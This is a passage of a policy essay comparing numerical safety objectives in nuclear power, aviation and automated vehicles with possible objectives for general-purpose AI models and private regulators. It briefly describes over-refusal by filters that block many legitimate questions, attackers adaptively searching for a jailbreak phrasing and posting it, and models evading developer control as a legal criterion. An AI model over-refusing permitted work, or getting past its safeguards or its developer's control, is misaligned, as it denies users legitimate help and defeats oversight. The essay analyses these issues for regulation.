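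Settling the number also took a long time. The FAA put the phrase "extremely improbable" into its regulations in 1970, and officials and manufacturers spent much of the next two decades working out how to show that a failure was that unlikely. The FAA's current guidance still includes a method for calculating a failure's average probability per flight hour.

### Software gets a level and no failure rate

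Engineers can estimate how often a pump will wear out by counting how often similar pumps have failed. They can't do this for a new program, because software fails from mistakes in its code or specification rather than from wear, and it fails the same way whenever the same conditions arise. Nobody could test the program for long enough to observe a failure rate either.

Regulators instead accept software developed under DO-178C, the private standard for aviation software. A manufacturer first works out the worst thing that could happen if the software fails. The severity of that outcome determines the software's level, and the level determines how much evidence the manufacturer must produce.

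| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

These objectives concern how the software is developed. For example, developers must trace requirements through to code and tests, and someone other than the programmer must check certain results. At Level A, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the code lowers the landing gear when the aircraft is slow and the pilot has pulled a lever, the tests must vary the speed and the lever separately.

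DO-178C doesn't allow a manufacturer to convert a software level into a probability. Level A means that the developers took great care, and the industry's safety record suggests that this care works, but nobody can show that it limits failures to one in a billion hours.

Aviation therefore uses something like a management standard where its performance standard stops working. As aircraft systems became more integrated, regulators extended these qualitative controls from software to whole functions of the aircraft (Sassofia, 2023).

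The method also depends on predicting the effect of a failure correctly. The 737 MAX had software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down. In its safety assessment, Boeing rated an unwanted activation as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the crews couldn't regain control, and 346 people died.

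### Europe's number and Britain's careful driver

Of these cases, automated vehicles are the most similar to AI, because the part that needs approval is largely a trained model. The European Union and Britain have chosen different kinds of objective for these vehicles.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. It gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, based on accidents involving European buses, coaches, lorries and cars.

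The regulation's number is only indicative, so the manufacturer proposes its own criteria for an acceptable risk and the approval authority decides whether to accept them. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objected to this when the regulation was in draft, arguing that regulators should set the acceptable level of safety and manufacturers should show that they meet it. That seems right to me, at least for a regulation that already contains a usable number.

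The unit affects how strict the number is. At an average speed of 50 kilometres an hour, one death in ten million hours is one in 500 million kilometres. A city shuttle that averages 25 kilometres an hour could cause twice as many deaths per kilometre and still meet the limit.

The French transport ministry's *Accident data for safety validation* (DGITM, 2022) calculated accident rates per kilometre, with separate analyses for motorway driving and urban public transport. It assumed that the rate for conventional vehicles is a fair reference for automated ones, and warned that its results can't be separated from the data and methods behind them.

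The regulation is still in force. The European Commission (2026) amended it in March, partly to make manufacturers responsible for arrangements with suppliers and service providers, so that the whole organisation behind a vehicle meets the safety management requirements.

Britain has so far not set a numerical safety target for automated vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for roads safer than they would be without automated vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for judging human driving. British courts have plenty of experience applying it.

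Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van and an automated car kills her. Under the European number, this counts as one death over the fleet's hours of operation, whoever was at fault. Under the British test, an official would ask whether a careful driver would have noticed the van and slowed down. The official can answer that after a single crash, or on a test track before any crash, whereas measuring a fatality rate requires an enormous amount of driving. But two experts can watch the same recording and disagree about what a careful driver would have done.

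The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published on 17 June, opened a consultation on a draft statement. The draft's ten principles cover matters such as obeying traffic law, predicting hazards and interacting safely with vulnerable road users.

techUK, in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, supported the decision to describe behaviour and avoid numerical targets. techUK represents technology companies, and it also asked for flexibility in applying the principles. The law firm Stewarts wanted stronger wording. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, objected that telling vehicles to "be considerate around" pedestrians and cyclists sounded weaker than the standard for a careful and competent driver.

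The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and in October the government was still analysing the responses. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects ministers to put the statement before Parliament in 2027. The government wants the whole Act in operation in the second half of that year, about nine years after the Law Commissions began reviewing the subject. Companies in the pilot scheme must already show that their vehicles are at least as safe as a competent and careful driver, according to Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road*.

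Ministers will probably need numbers again once the vehicles are on the road. The Act requires them to assess the automated fleet's performance every year, and it's hard to see how they could decide whether roads have become safer without counting crashes. The National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports that, under the draft principles, comparisons with human drivers would have to use data that comes from similar places and circumstances and represents Great Britain well enough.

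### What made the numbers possible

All of these numbers depended on agreement about the harm. Engineers, campaigners and manufacturers argued about how many deaths were tolerable, but they all accepted that deaths counted as harm. When the NRC considered contaminated farmland, it had no agreed measure of the damage and no reliable way to predict it, and it did not set a goal.

Regulators also knew the base rate, meaning how often the harm already happened, so they could ask for a risk that was small compared with ordinary accidents, or somewhat lower than the existing crash rate. This is much easier than choosing a tolerable risk without a baseline. In 1976 the advisory committee had suggested limiting serious reactor accidents to one per million reactor-years, but it defined "serious" as about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized jet. Tying the limit to everyday risks gave people a better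 reason to accept it.

The nuclear and aviation numbers also relied on a causal model linking the failure of a part to deaths. An engineer can trace how a broken valve could damage the core and release radiation, and work out which improvement would reduce the risk most. Nobody can do this nearly as well for the neural network that recognises pedestrians in an automated car. Officials can still use the European number because they can compare the car's overall record with that of human drivers, but the number gives engineers little help in deciding what to change.

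Regulators found it easier to set a number because each technology was used within set limits, and a general-purpose AI model has no comparable limits. A reactor stays on one site, and an airliner flies within certified limits of weight, speed and altitude. An automated vehicle has an operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds and weather conditions that its approval covers. A manufacturer can restrict a car to motorways in daylight and use accident data from those conditions.

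The products changed slowly too, which gave regulators time. The NRC took seven years to get from the first recommendation after Three Mile Island to its health objectives, and another eleven to reach a workable target for early releases. Most of the reactors operating at the end of those 18 years already existed or were under construction at the start. But the makers of an automated car can change how it drives with a software update, so last year's record may not reflect how it drives now.

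The nuclear and aviation numbers cover accidents but not attacks. The NRC excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material from its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks. The aviation definitions that Sassofia reproduces exclude sabotage from the outside events that engineers assess. Both industries guard against attacks with separate security rules, which don't depend on estimating how often someone will try.

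Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles* explains that Britain's draft principles likewise have no separate principle on resistance to hacking. A government that wanted a number for the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack couldn't use the method from nuclear power or aviation, because regulators in both industries left deliberate harm out of the calculation.

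## How much evidence a numerical objective needs

Once a government sets a numerical objective, somebody has to collect enough evidence to show whether a private regulator is meeting it. When the harm is rare, this takes far more evidence than most people would guess.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same small probability p of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can reject any value of p that would have made such a clean record very unlikely. By convention, "very unlikely" means 5 percent:

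(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes a number of trials without failing, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 divided by that number, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. To show that a system fails less than once in a million trials, a tester needs about 3 million trials with no failures.

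### Cars and software

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an engineering news article, gives their benchmark as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate for human drivers. The rule of three turns this into a distance:

3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

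A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't use test driving alone to show, before release, that the cars were safe.

A car twice as safe as a human driver would still cause 1.5 deaths on average over 275 million miles, so it would have only a 22 percent chance of passing this test by driving that far without a death. After one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Some of the comparisons Kalra and Paddock considered would take hundreds of billions of miles.

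Ten years later, one company has nearly covered the distance. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its main comparison with human drivers counts crashes that cause death or serious injury. The published figures imply about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. If Waymo's true average over that distance were as high as eight, it would have had less than a 5 percent chance of three or fewer. Its rate of serious crashes is therefore very probably less than a seventh of the human rate, if the human benchmark is right.

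That is strong evidence, although Waymo did the analysis itself and, as Quartz (2026) notes, its cars drive only on urban roads it has mapped in advance. Waymo collected the evidence by carrying passengers through cities for years, so a licensing office that had demanded it before granting a license would never have got it.

Software for aircraft controls faces a much stricter limit of fewer than one failure per billion hours. To show that its software meets this limit, a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand.

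In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined two possible shortcuts. The first is a reliability growth model, which records how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults and extends the trend. They found that it still needed far too much testing.

The second approach is to have separate teams write the same program, so that one version can take over when another fails. The chance of both failing together is tiny only if their failures are independent, and two teams can easily make the same mistake in the hardest part. Showing that they haven't would require observing how often the versions fail together, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard of reliability. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded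 that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

### Two regulators with ten years of records

The same problem affects the licence test in a regulatory market. Suppose two private regulators each oversee three AI developers for ten years, which gives each of them 30 developer-years of experience. Under the better regulator, serious incidents happen at a rate of 0.01 per developer-year. Under the worse one, the rate is 0.05. (These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

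The better regulator should expect 0.3 incidents over the decade and the worse one 1.5. If incidents happen independently, the chance of having none is e⁻⁰·³, or 74 percent, for the better regulator and e⁻¹·⁵, or 22 percent, for the worse one.

| Serious incidents in ten years | Better regulator | Worse regulator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| One | 22% | 33% |
| Two or more | 4% | 44% |

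So a regulator that is five times worse has a better than one in five chance of a record with no incidents. Such a record would prove little. By the rule of three, 30 developer-years without an incident give an upper bound of 3/30, or 0.1 incidents per developer-year, which is twice the worse regulator's rate. A regulator with three clients would need 100 years without an incident to show that its rate is no higher than 0.01.

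Revoking a licence after a single incident doesn't work well either. It would remove the worse regulator 78 percent of the time, but also the better one 26 percent of the time. The regulator's lawyers would point out that exactly one incident is only about 1.5 times as likely under the worse regulator as under the better one. Waiting for a second incident protects the better regulator but leaves the worse one in business more than half the time.

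Comparing the two regulators' records doesn't help much, because about a third of the time the records would be tied or would rank the regulators in the wrong order.

More clients would solve the problem. If each regulator oversaw 300 companies, we would expect 30 incidents in ten years under the better regulator and 150 under the worse one, so they would be easy to tell apart. That many clients may be realistic for regulators of banks or of businesses that use hiring software. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced general-purpose models, and dividing them among competing regulators leaves even less evidence about each one. To keep the chance of either mistake to 5 percent, the government would need about 183 developer-years of data per regulator, which would take 61 years to collect if each had three clients.

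The example also makes generous assumptions. It assumes that each regulator's rate stays constant for a decade, even though its clients would replace their models many times in that period, and that officials notice every incident and can tell which developer's model was involved.

A government could still revoke a licence after one disaster, on the grounds that the threat will make all regulators more careful. That may be reasonable if the disaster is bad enough. But it is closer to strict liability than to a finding that the regulator did poor work, and the government should write this condition into the licence in advance.

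### Attackers don't choose at random

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble the conditions the system will meet in use. That assumption is fair for traffic but fails for an attacker, who looks for the one request that works.

Suppose one phrasing in ten million gets a model to help with a cyberattack. A tester who tries 100,000 phrasings at random has about a 1 percent chance of finding one that works. If none works, the tester can correctly report that no more than 3 in 100,000 succeed. An attacker, however, adjusts each attempt based on how the model responded to the last one. Once he finds a phrasing that works, he can use it every time and post it online, and the model's failure rate may then be close to 100 percent for everyone who reads the post.

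Extra random trials hardly help, because they measure how common the dangerous phrasings are, while the attacker needs only one.

Testers can instead imitate attackers by hiring skilled people to search for a way past the safeguards. The result describes how much effort failed, such as ten specialists finding nothing in 500 hours. This is useful evidence, and a government could turn it into a metric by requiring safeguards to withstand a team with defined skills for a set number of hours. But no formula converts it into a probability of misuse, because the specialists aren't a random sample of the world's attackers and somebody may publish a better technique soon after the test.

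### Counting smaller incidents

A regulator can get around the shortage of data by counting more frequent events. Crashes that set off an airbag are much more common than deaths, so counting them shows sooner whether a fleet is safe. The counts below are approximations calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences for its 271.3 million miles.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
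|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 |

The difference in airbag crashes was already clear a year earlier. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Waymo's fleet had 34 airbag crashes in its first 96 million miles, against 159 expected from human drivers. The newsletter also reviewed the 45 most serious recent crashes one by one, finding details that a count leaves out. The crash most clearly Waymo's fault involved a wheel coming off, which had nothing to do with the driving software.

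The two private regulators would be much easier to tell apart by counting lesser incidents. Suppose these are 100 times as common as serious ones. The better regulator's three clients would then have about 3 a year in total, and the worse regulator's about 15. If the government failed any regulator whose clients had nine or more in one year, it would judge either regulator wrongly less than 4 percent of the time.

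This works only if the ratio of serious to lesser incidents is about the same for both regulators. Waymo's ratio is very different from that of human drivers, who have about one serious crash for every 18 that injure someone. At the human ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would imply about 10 serious ones, but it had about 3. Estimating serious crashes from injury crashes would therefore make Waymo look more dangerous than it was. The same method would make a private regulator look more effective than it was if its clients prevented many small incidents but few large ones.

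Incidents are also hard to count. Waymo has to report even minor contact that causes damage, but about 32 percent of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police, so the company adjusts the human injury rate upwards. For AI misuse, the equivalent of a minor crash might be a user who gets part of the way to working malware before the developer closes the account. Nobody knows how many such users go unnoticed. A private regulator that makes its clients monitor more closely will find more of them, so a licence condition that penalises high counts would discourage it from requiring close monitoring.

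### Multiplying the steps of an attack

The other way to deal with the shortage is to break a rare event into steps, estimate each step and multiply the estimates. Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of a meltdown this way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Murray works at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage AI risks.

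In one scenario, criminal gangs of about ten people break into businesses with 75 to 250 employees through flaws in the businesses' public websites or devices. They steal the data, encrypt the company's systems and demand a ransom. The model first estimates the yearly damage when the gangs have little or no help from AI.

| Input | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
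| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom cost per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.3 million | $0.65 million | $1.5 million |

The chance that an attempt succeeds is itself a product of steps, such as getting in, gaining administrator rights and spreading through the network. Each estimate assumes that the previous step has worked, so the steps don't have to be independent. For example, Murray and colleagues put the chance of spreading through the network at 65 percent and the chance of successfully encrypting the files at 80 percent. All the steps together come to 6.4 percent, and the yearly damage is:

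10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

Some of these inputs are little better than educated guesses. Murray and colleagues had three estimates for the number of attempts per year: 150 based on a gang's working capacity, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on the income needed to keep a gang motivated. They settled on 200, giving most weight to the first. They had no better data because criminals rarely report failed attempts.

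If every input in the table took its low value and the success rate stayed at 6.4 percent, the damage would be about $1.7 million a year. If every input took its high value, it would be about $2.4 billion. Both extremes are very unlikely, but for the number of gangs alone, the high value is 40 times the low one.

Adding AI makes the range wider. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each input would change if an AI model could solve particular hacking test problems. They made their estimates separately, discussed them and then revised them. Consulting experts is expensive and slow, so for the other eight scenarios Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate five different experts.

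In the ransomware scenario, the human experts predicted much larger increases in damage than the simulated experts did, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts were also very unsure about individual steps. They estimated that a gang using the best AI of autumn 2025 would have between an 18 and 93 percent chance of getting into the network.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but argue that publishing them is still worthwhile because experts can then see which input they disagree about. That is a good reason for a government to commission such models, which could also help it decide which kinds of attack private regulators should worry about most. However, the estimates are too unreliable to justify revoking a licence, because choosing a different panel of experts could change them tenfold.

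Biological risk is even harder to estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cyberattack experts can draw on decades of incident records, while experts on biological attacks mostly have to reason about events that have never happened.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models what would happen if AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a dangerous virus by 10 percentage points. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, which would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. A summary by GovAI, the research organisation that published the report, gives somewhat different figures (a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent and about 10,000 deaths) and describes all the forecasts as highly uncertain.

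*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters, asked about human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

Experience won't show soon enough to be useful which of these figures is right. If the yearly risk is 0.3 percent, the chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 97 percent. If the risk is 1.5 percent, five times as high, the chance is still 86 percent. By the rule of three, it would take 200 years without such an epidemic to reject the higher figure.

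The cyber model also leaves out the strength of a developer's safeguards, which is the factor a private regulator can influence most. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities, because people still regularly get past the safeguards on leading models. Two developers with equally capable models would therefore get the same risk estimate, even if one had much stronger safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the estimate by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. To use that probability in a licence test, the government would have to estimate it separately for each regulator's clients, against attackers who keep trying until they get past the safeguards.

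## What a safety objective for a general-purpose model can refer to

A car regulator knows to count crashes, but a general-purpose model has no obvious equivalent. A government therefore has to decide what its safety objective refers to before it can debate thresholds or evidence. It could limit the harm that models actually cause, set conditions on their dangerous capabilities, require safeguards of a certain strength, or try to limit overall risk. Laws, standards and company policies already use all four approaches, but each leaves out something a licensing office would need.

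### Why generality makes objectives hard to write

A model developer, unlike a car maker, doesn't know how customers will use its product. They may use a model to mark homework, run a warehouse or plan a chemistry experiment, and they keep finding new uses after release.

Some people therefore compare these models to electricity, since nobody expects a power company to foresee everything that people might plug in. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) reply in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that courts already deal with long chains of cause and effect by deciding which consequences count. A government could do the same for AI, for example by counting attacks that a model helped with but not jobs lost to automation. They think the case for holding developers responsible is strongest where a single event could do large-scale harm and no other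 business stands between the developer and the user.

Even with a narrow list of harms, the same answer can help people with legitimate aims and people with harmful ones. An explanation of why a virus escapes a vaccine can help someone improve the vaccine or defeat it, and the developer usually can't check who asked.

The harm also depends on who deploys the model and what they connect it to. A model that only writes text can describe how to shut down a water pump, but a model with a login to the utility's controls can shut it down. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) traces risk to the combination of models, tools and working environments, as well as to individual answers. A verifier who tested only the model would miss the risks that come from this combination.

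Making a model refuse more requests also blocks legitimate ones. Suppose a model receives a million biology questions, and 100 of them come from people planning harm. A filter that stops 95 percent of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 5 percent of the others would stop 95 dangerous questions and about 50,000 innocent ones. Some of those would come from students who could open a textbook instead, but others would come from people developing vaccines. If the objective covers only dangerous questions, a private regulator can meet it by blocking far too many harmless ones, though its clients would lose customers and press for a looser filter.

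### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) contains an unusually exact definition of the harm. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

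- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something like murder, theft or extortion, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

This definition is better than "reasonably low" because someone can count deaths and add up damage, but it still leaves gaps. Suppose criminals use a model to help with 1,000 ransomware attacks that cost $2 million each. The total is $2 billion, but no single incident comes near the damage threshold. An earlier version of the bill might have covered these attacks because it included a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. That version also set the casualty threshold at more than 100. Even one attack costing $2 billion could fall outside the final definition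 if people directed it throughout, because the clause on cyberattacks covers only what a model does without real supervision.

The larger omission is that the definition fixes how big a catastrophe is but sets no limit on its probability. One developer might estimate the yearly chance of such an event at 1 in 50, and another at 1 in 50,000. The word "material" might exclude the smaller risk, but it doesn't make the larger one unlawful.

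California's definition doesn't need a probability, because it is part of a transparency law and not a limit on risk. The definition determines which dangers a large developer must address in its published safety framework, and the developer chooses its own thresholds for deciding when a model could pose such a danger. A licensing office that used the definition as an objective would have to add a probability.

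If the objective were simply that no catastrophes occur, a private regulator would meet it every year until one did, even if it was managing the risk badly. After a catastrophe, lawyers would argue about what "materially contribute" means. For example, an attacker might have asked a model 200 questions but also used textbooks, a rented laboratory and advice from a former colleague. Koessler and colleagues start from the usual legal test of whether the harm would have occurred without the model, but add that causation alone may be too broad in practice, because a model can make a marginal contribution to an enormous number of harms.

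California also excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose model. This rule is sensible for a single fact, but a model may help most by gathering scattered facts and explaining why an experiment went wrong. If a model gave someone 200 answers, a lawyer could argue that each one was already in a library.

### What the model can do

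Developers have mostly chosen capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer promises to add protection, because a verifier can test a model's abilities before anyone gets hurt. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a version of a policy first released in September 2023. Anthropic describes the original principle as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model can provide enough biological knowledge to help someone create a dangerous weapon, the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model.

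A capability threshold triggers safeguards rather than forbidding the capability. Private regulators in a regulatory market don't build the models, so a regulator may be doing an excellent job even if all its clients have models with expert knowledge of viruses. The government would have to judge whether the regulator noticed when each model crossed the threshold, and whether the right safeguards followed.

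The threshold is also only a proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues note that harm depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how capable those people are and how well society has prepared. They found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause a disaster and paid less attention to how likely this was. A developer could therefore unknowingly guard heavily against a cyber ability that adds little risk and lightly against a biological one that adds much more.

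Safety objectives are also hard to word precisely. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published template language for developers. Under the template, cyber risk is unacceptable when a model can autonomously carry out attacks of a given sophistication. That is clearer than "dangerous at hacking", but testers still have to decide which tasks represent such an attack and how often the model must succeed.

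Developers can also rewrite their own thresholds. Anthropic's policy went through at least six versions between September 2023 and April 2026, and Anthropic updated its policy page again on 26 May. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2026 rewrite turned some of the company's earlier commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. For example, it recommends that developers offer a "strong argument", at certain levels of capability, that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic says it will promote these recommendations but doesn't promise to follow them if other developers don't. It does promise to keep at least its ASL-3 protections (a level on its own scale) for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.

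Developers have good reasons to revise their safety policies. Anthropic notes that the models of 2023 were essentially chat programs, whereas current ones can browse the web, write and run code, and use computers. But if a licence condition refers to each developer's current thresholds, developers can change the government's objective by revising them.

Legislators have also used the amount of computation that goes into training a model, which is even easier to measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk (roughly, a large-scale danger specific to the most advanced models) if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues would use such a threshold only to decide which models need a closer look. Such thresholds go out of date quickly. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that the code would apply to about 5 to 15 companies,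 but warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years.

### Refusing 95 percent of the questions

China's standards for generative AI apply a numerical test to one safeguard, the model's refusals. The test first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), written by National Technical Committee 260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee. A company prepares at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. An assessor draws at least 300 at random from each set. The model passes if it refuses at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and at most 5 percent of those it should answer.

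The second number, the score on permitted questions, is the best part of this test. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the prohibited questions but fail every permitted one. Any government that sets a refusal target could and should also score models on permitted questions.

The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, built on the earlier document. It kept both percentages and the samples of 300, but moved them to an appendix marked "for reference". On refusals, the main text requires only that a model refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and answer the rest. Its one numerical requirement for answers is that at least 90 percent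 of a sample must be free of 31 listed risks.

Neither version would do much to limit help with biological weapons. The prohibited questions must cover 17 kinds of content, such as inciting people to overthrow the state, promoting terrorism, and nine forms of discrimination. None of these mentions biological weapons, although one is a catch-all for other illegal content. A company could therefore assemble 500 acceptable questions without including one about a pathogen. The 2024 document does mention biological weapons, as one of the long-term risks that companies should watch.

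The company also writes its own questions, and under the 2024 document it could run the assessment itself. If it wants a high score, it can choose prohibited questions that its model reliably recognises. A licensing office could fix this by keeping a secret set of questions, but such a test still might not predict real misuse.

A refusal rate also counts every mistake equally. On a test of 300 questions, a model that answers 15 with offensive jokes and a model that answers 15 with advice on growing a dangerous virus would both score 95 percent. Chance is a smaller problem, but it can still change the result. A model whose true refusal rate is 93 percent would pass the same test, with a pass mark of 95 percent, about one time in ten.

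A model's refusal rate doesn't depend on what the model knows. Suppose an old, weak model refuses 60 percent of questions about weapons and answers the rest with nonsense, while a much more capable model refuses 96 percent and gives expert answers to the rest. If the target lies between those rates, the weak model fails and the capable one passes, although the capable one is far more useful to an attacker. A safeguard target therefore makes sense only alongside some measure of capability.

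### Acceptable risk, as judged by the developer

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further and addresses risk as a whole. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes what the makers of the most advanced models should do. A developer identifies the systemic risks from its model, develops scenarios for each, and estimates their probability and severity. It then compares the results with the acceptance criteria in its safety framework, leaving a safety margin. If the risks aren't acceptable, it must not proceed until it has added protections and repeated the assessment.

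The research centre CSET notes that developers decide how much risk to accept, but must set these acceptance criteria in advance, so they can't simply relax them when a release is approaching. This also stops a company from loosening its criteria after seeing an alarming result.

The constraint is weaker between releases. A developer may revise its framework if it records how and why, and must confirm the framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. The Code requires frameworks to be "state-of-the-art", so a developer couldn't credibly remove a tier that all its competitors use, though it could still argue for moving one.

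The Code also lets developers estimate risk in words, such as by rating a risk as "moderate" or combining an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact. One analyst might use "unlikely" to mean 1 in 10, and another 1 in 10,000.

An objective that is officially about risk becomes largely about capability when developers write their criteria. The Code requires measurable risk tiers, which developers must define by what a model can do. They may add estimates of risk but don't have to. This is understandable, since abilities are easier to test. But the developer must then explain why staying within a tier keeps the risk acceptable, and that explanation is only as good as the developer's knowledge of attackers, safeguards and the other factors that determine whether an ability leads to disaster.

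As with any management standard, two developers can comply while accepting very different risks. A licensing office would have the same problem with two private regulators, since both could comply while allowing very different risks.

### Should the government choose the number?

Koessler and colleagues argue that governments should eventually decide how much danger the public must bear, because governments are the most legitimate bodies to do so. Their paper proposes explicit risk thresholds, such as a limit, in percentage points, on how much AI may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

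A threshold like this can work directly or indirectly. Used directly, it requires a developer to estimate the risk before a release and add safeguards if the estimate is too high. The indirect method takes three steps:

1. Set the acceptable risk.
2. Model how an AI system's abilities could lead to the harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards, and use that as the capability threshold.

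Koessler and colleagues mainly favour the indirect method, which resembles how the American nuclear regulator uses its safety goals to judge its own rules. The method also suits a regulatory market, because the government could take the first step and private regulators could compete to take the others well.

Measuring different dangers in the same unit would let the government compare them. If it expresses both cyber and biological risk in expected deaths, it can see when developers are spending heavily on the smaller one. Setting a risk limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to justify accepting a bad result, and leaves the company free to find better safeguards.

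Before choosing a number, the government has to decide what the number covers. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for flying debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to their sum. Someone who compared the new limit with only one of the old ones would have thought safety had become much worse.

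The period matters as well. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would fit the business cycle, but note that building a biological weapon might take several years and so fall outside that period.

The baseline is harder to settle. Suppose five developers are about to release equally capable models, each of which alone would add a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack per year. If each developer counts the other four models as part of the baseline, each can claim that its own model adds almost no risk, and all five would pass. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to.

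The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably, as the forecasts for ransomware and epidemics showed. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on would-be attackers. Koessler and colleagues largely concede this. For now, they want developers to rely mainly on capability thresholds, with risk thresholds informing decisions but not determining them.

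That is sensible advice for a company planning a release, but it creates a problem for a licensing office. If the office revoked a regulator's licence on the basis of a risk threshold alone, the regulator's lawyers could quote the leading advocates of such thresholds against the decision.

A strict threshold also encourages low estimates of risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, and dividing an attack into stages so that different experts estimate each one and none controls the final figure. But in a regulatory market, the developer wants to release its model and the private regulator wants to keep the developer as a client, so both have a reason to prefer a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues accept that the government may have to make its own estimates to check compliance, but private regulators are supposed to take over this kind of technical work.

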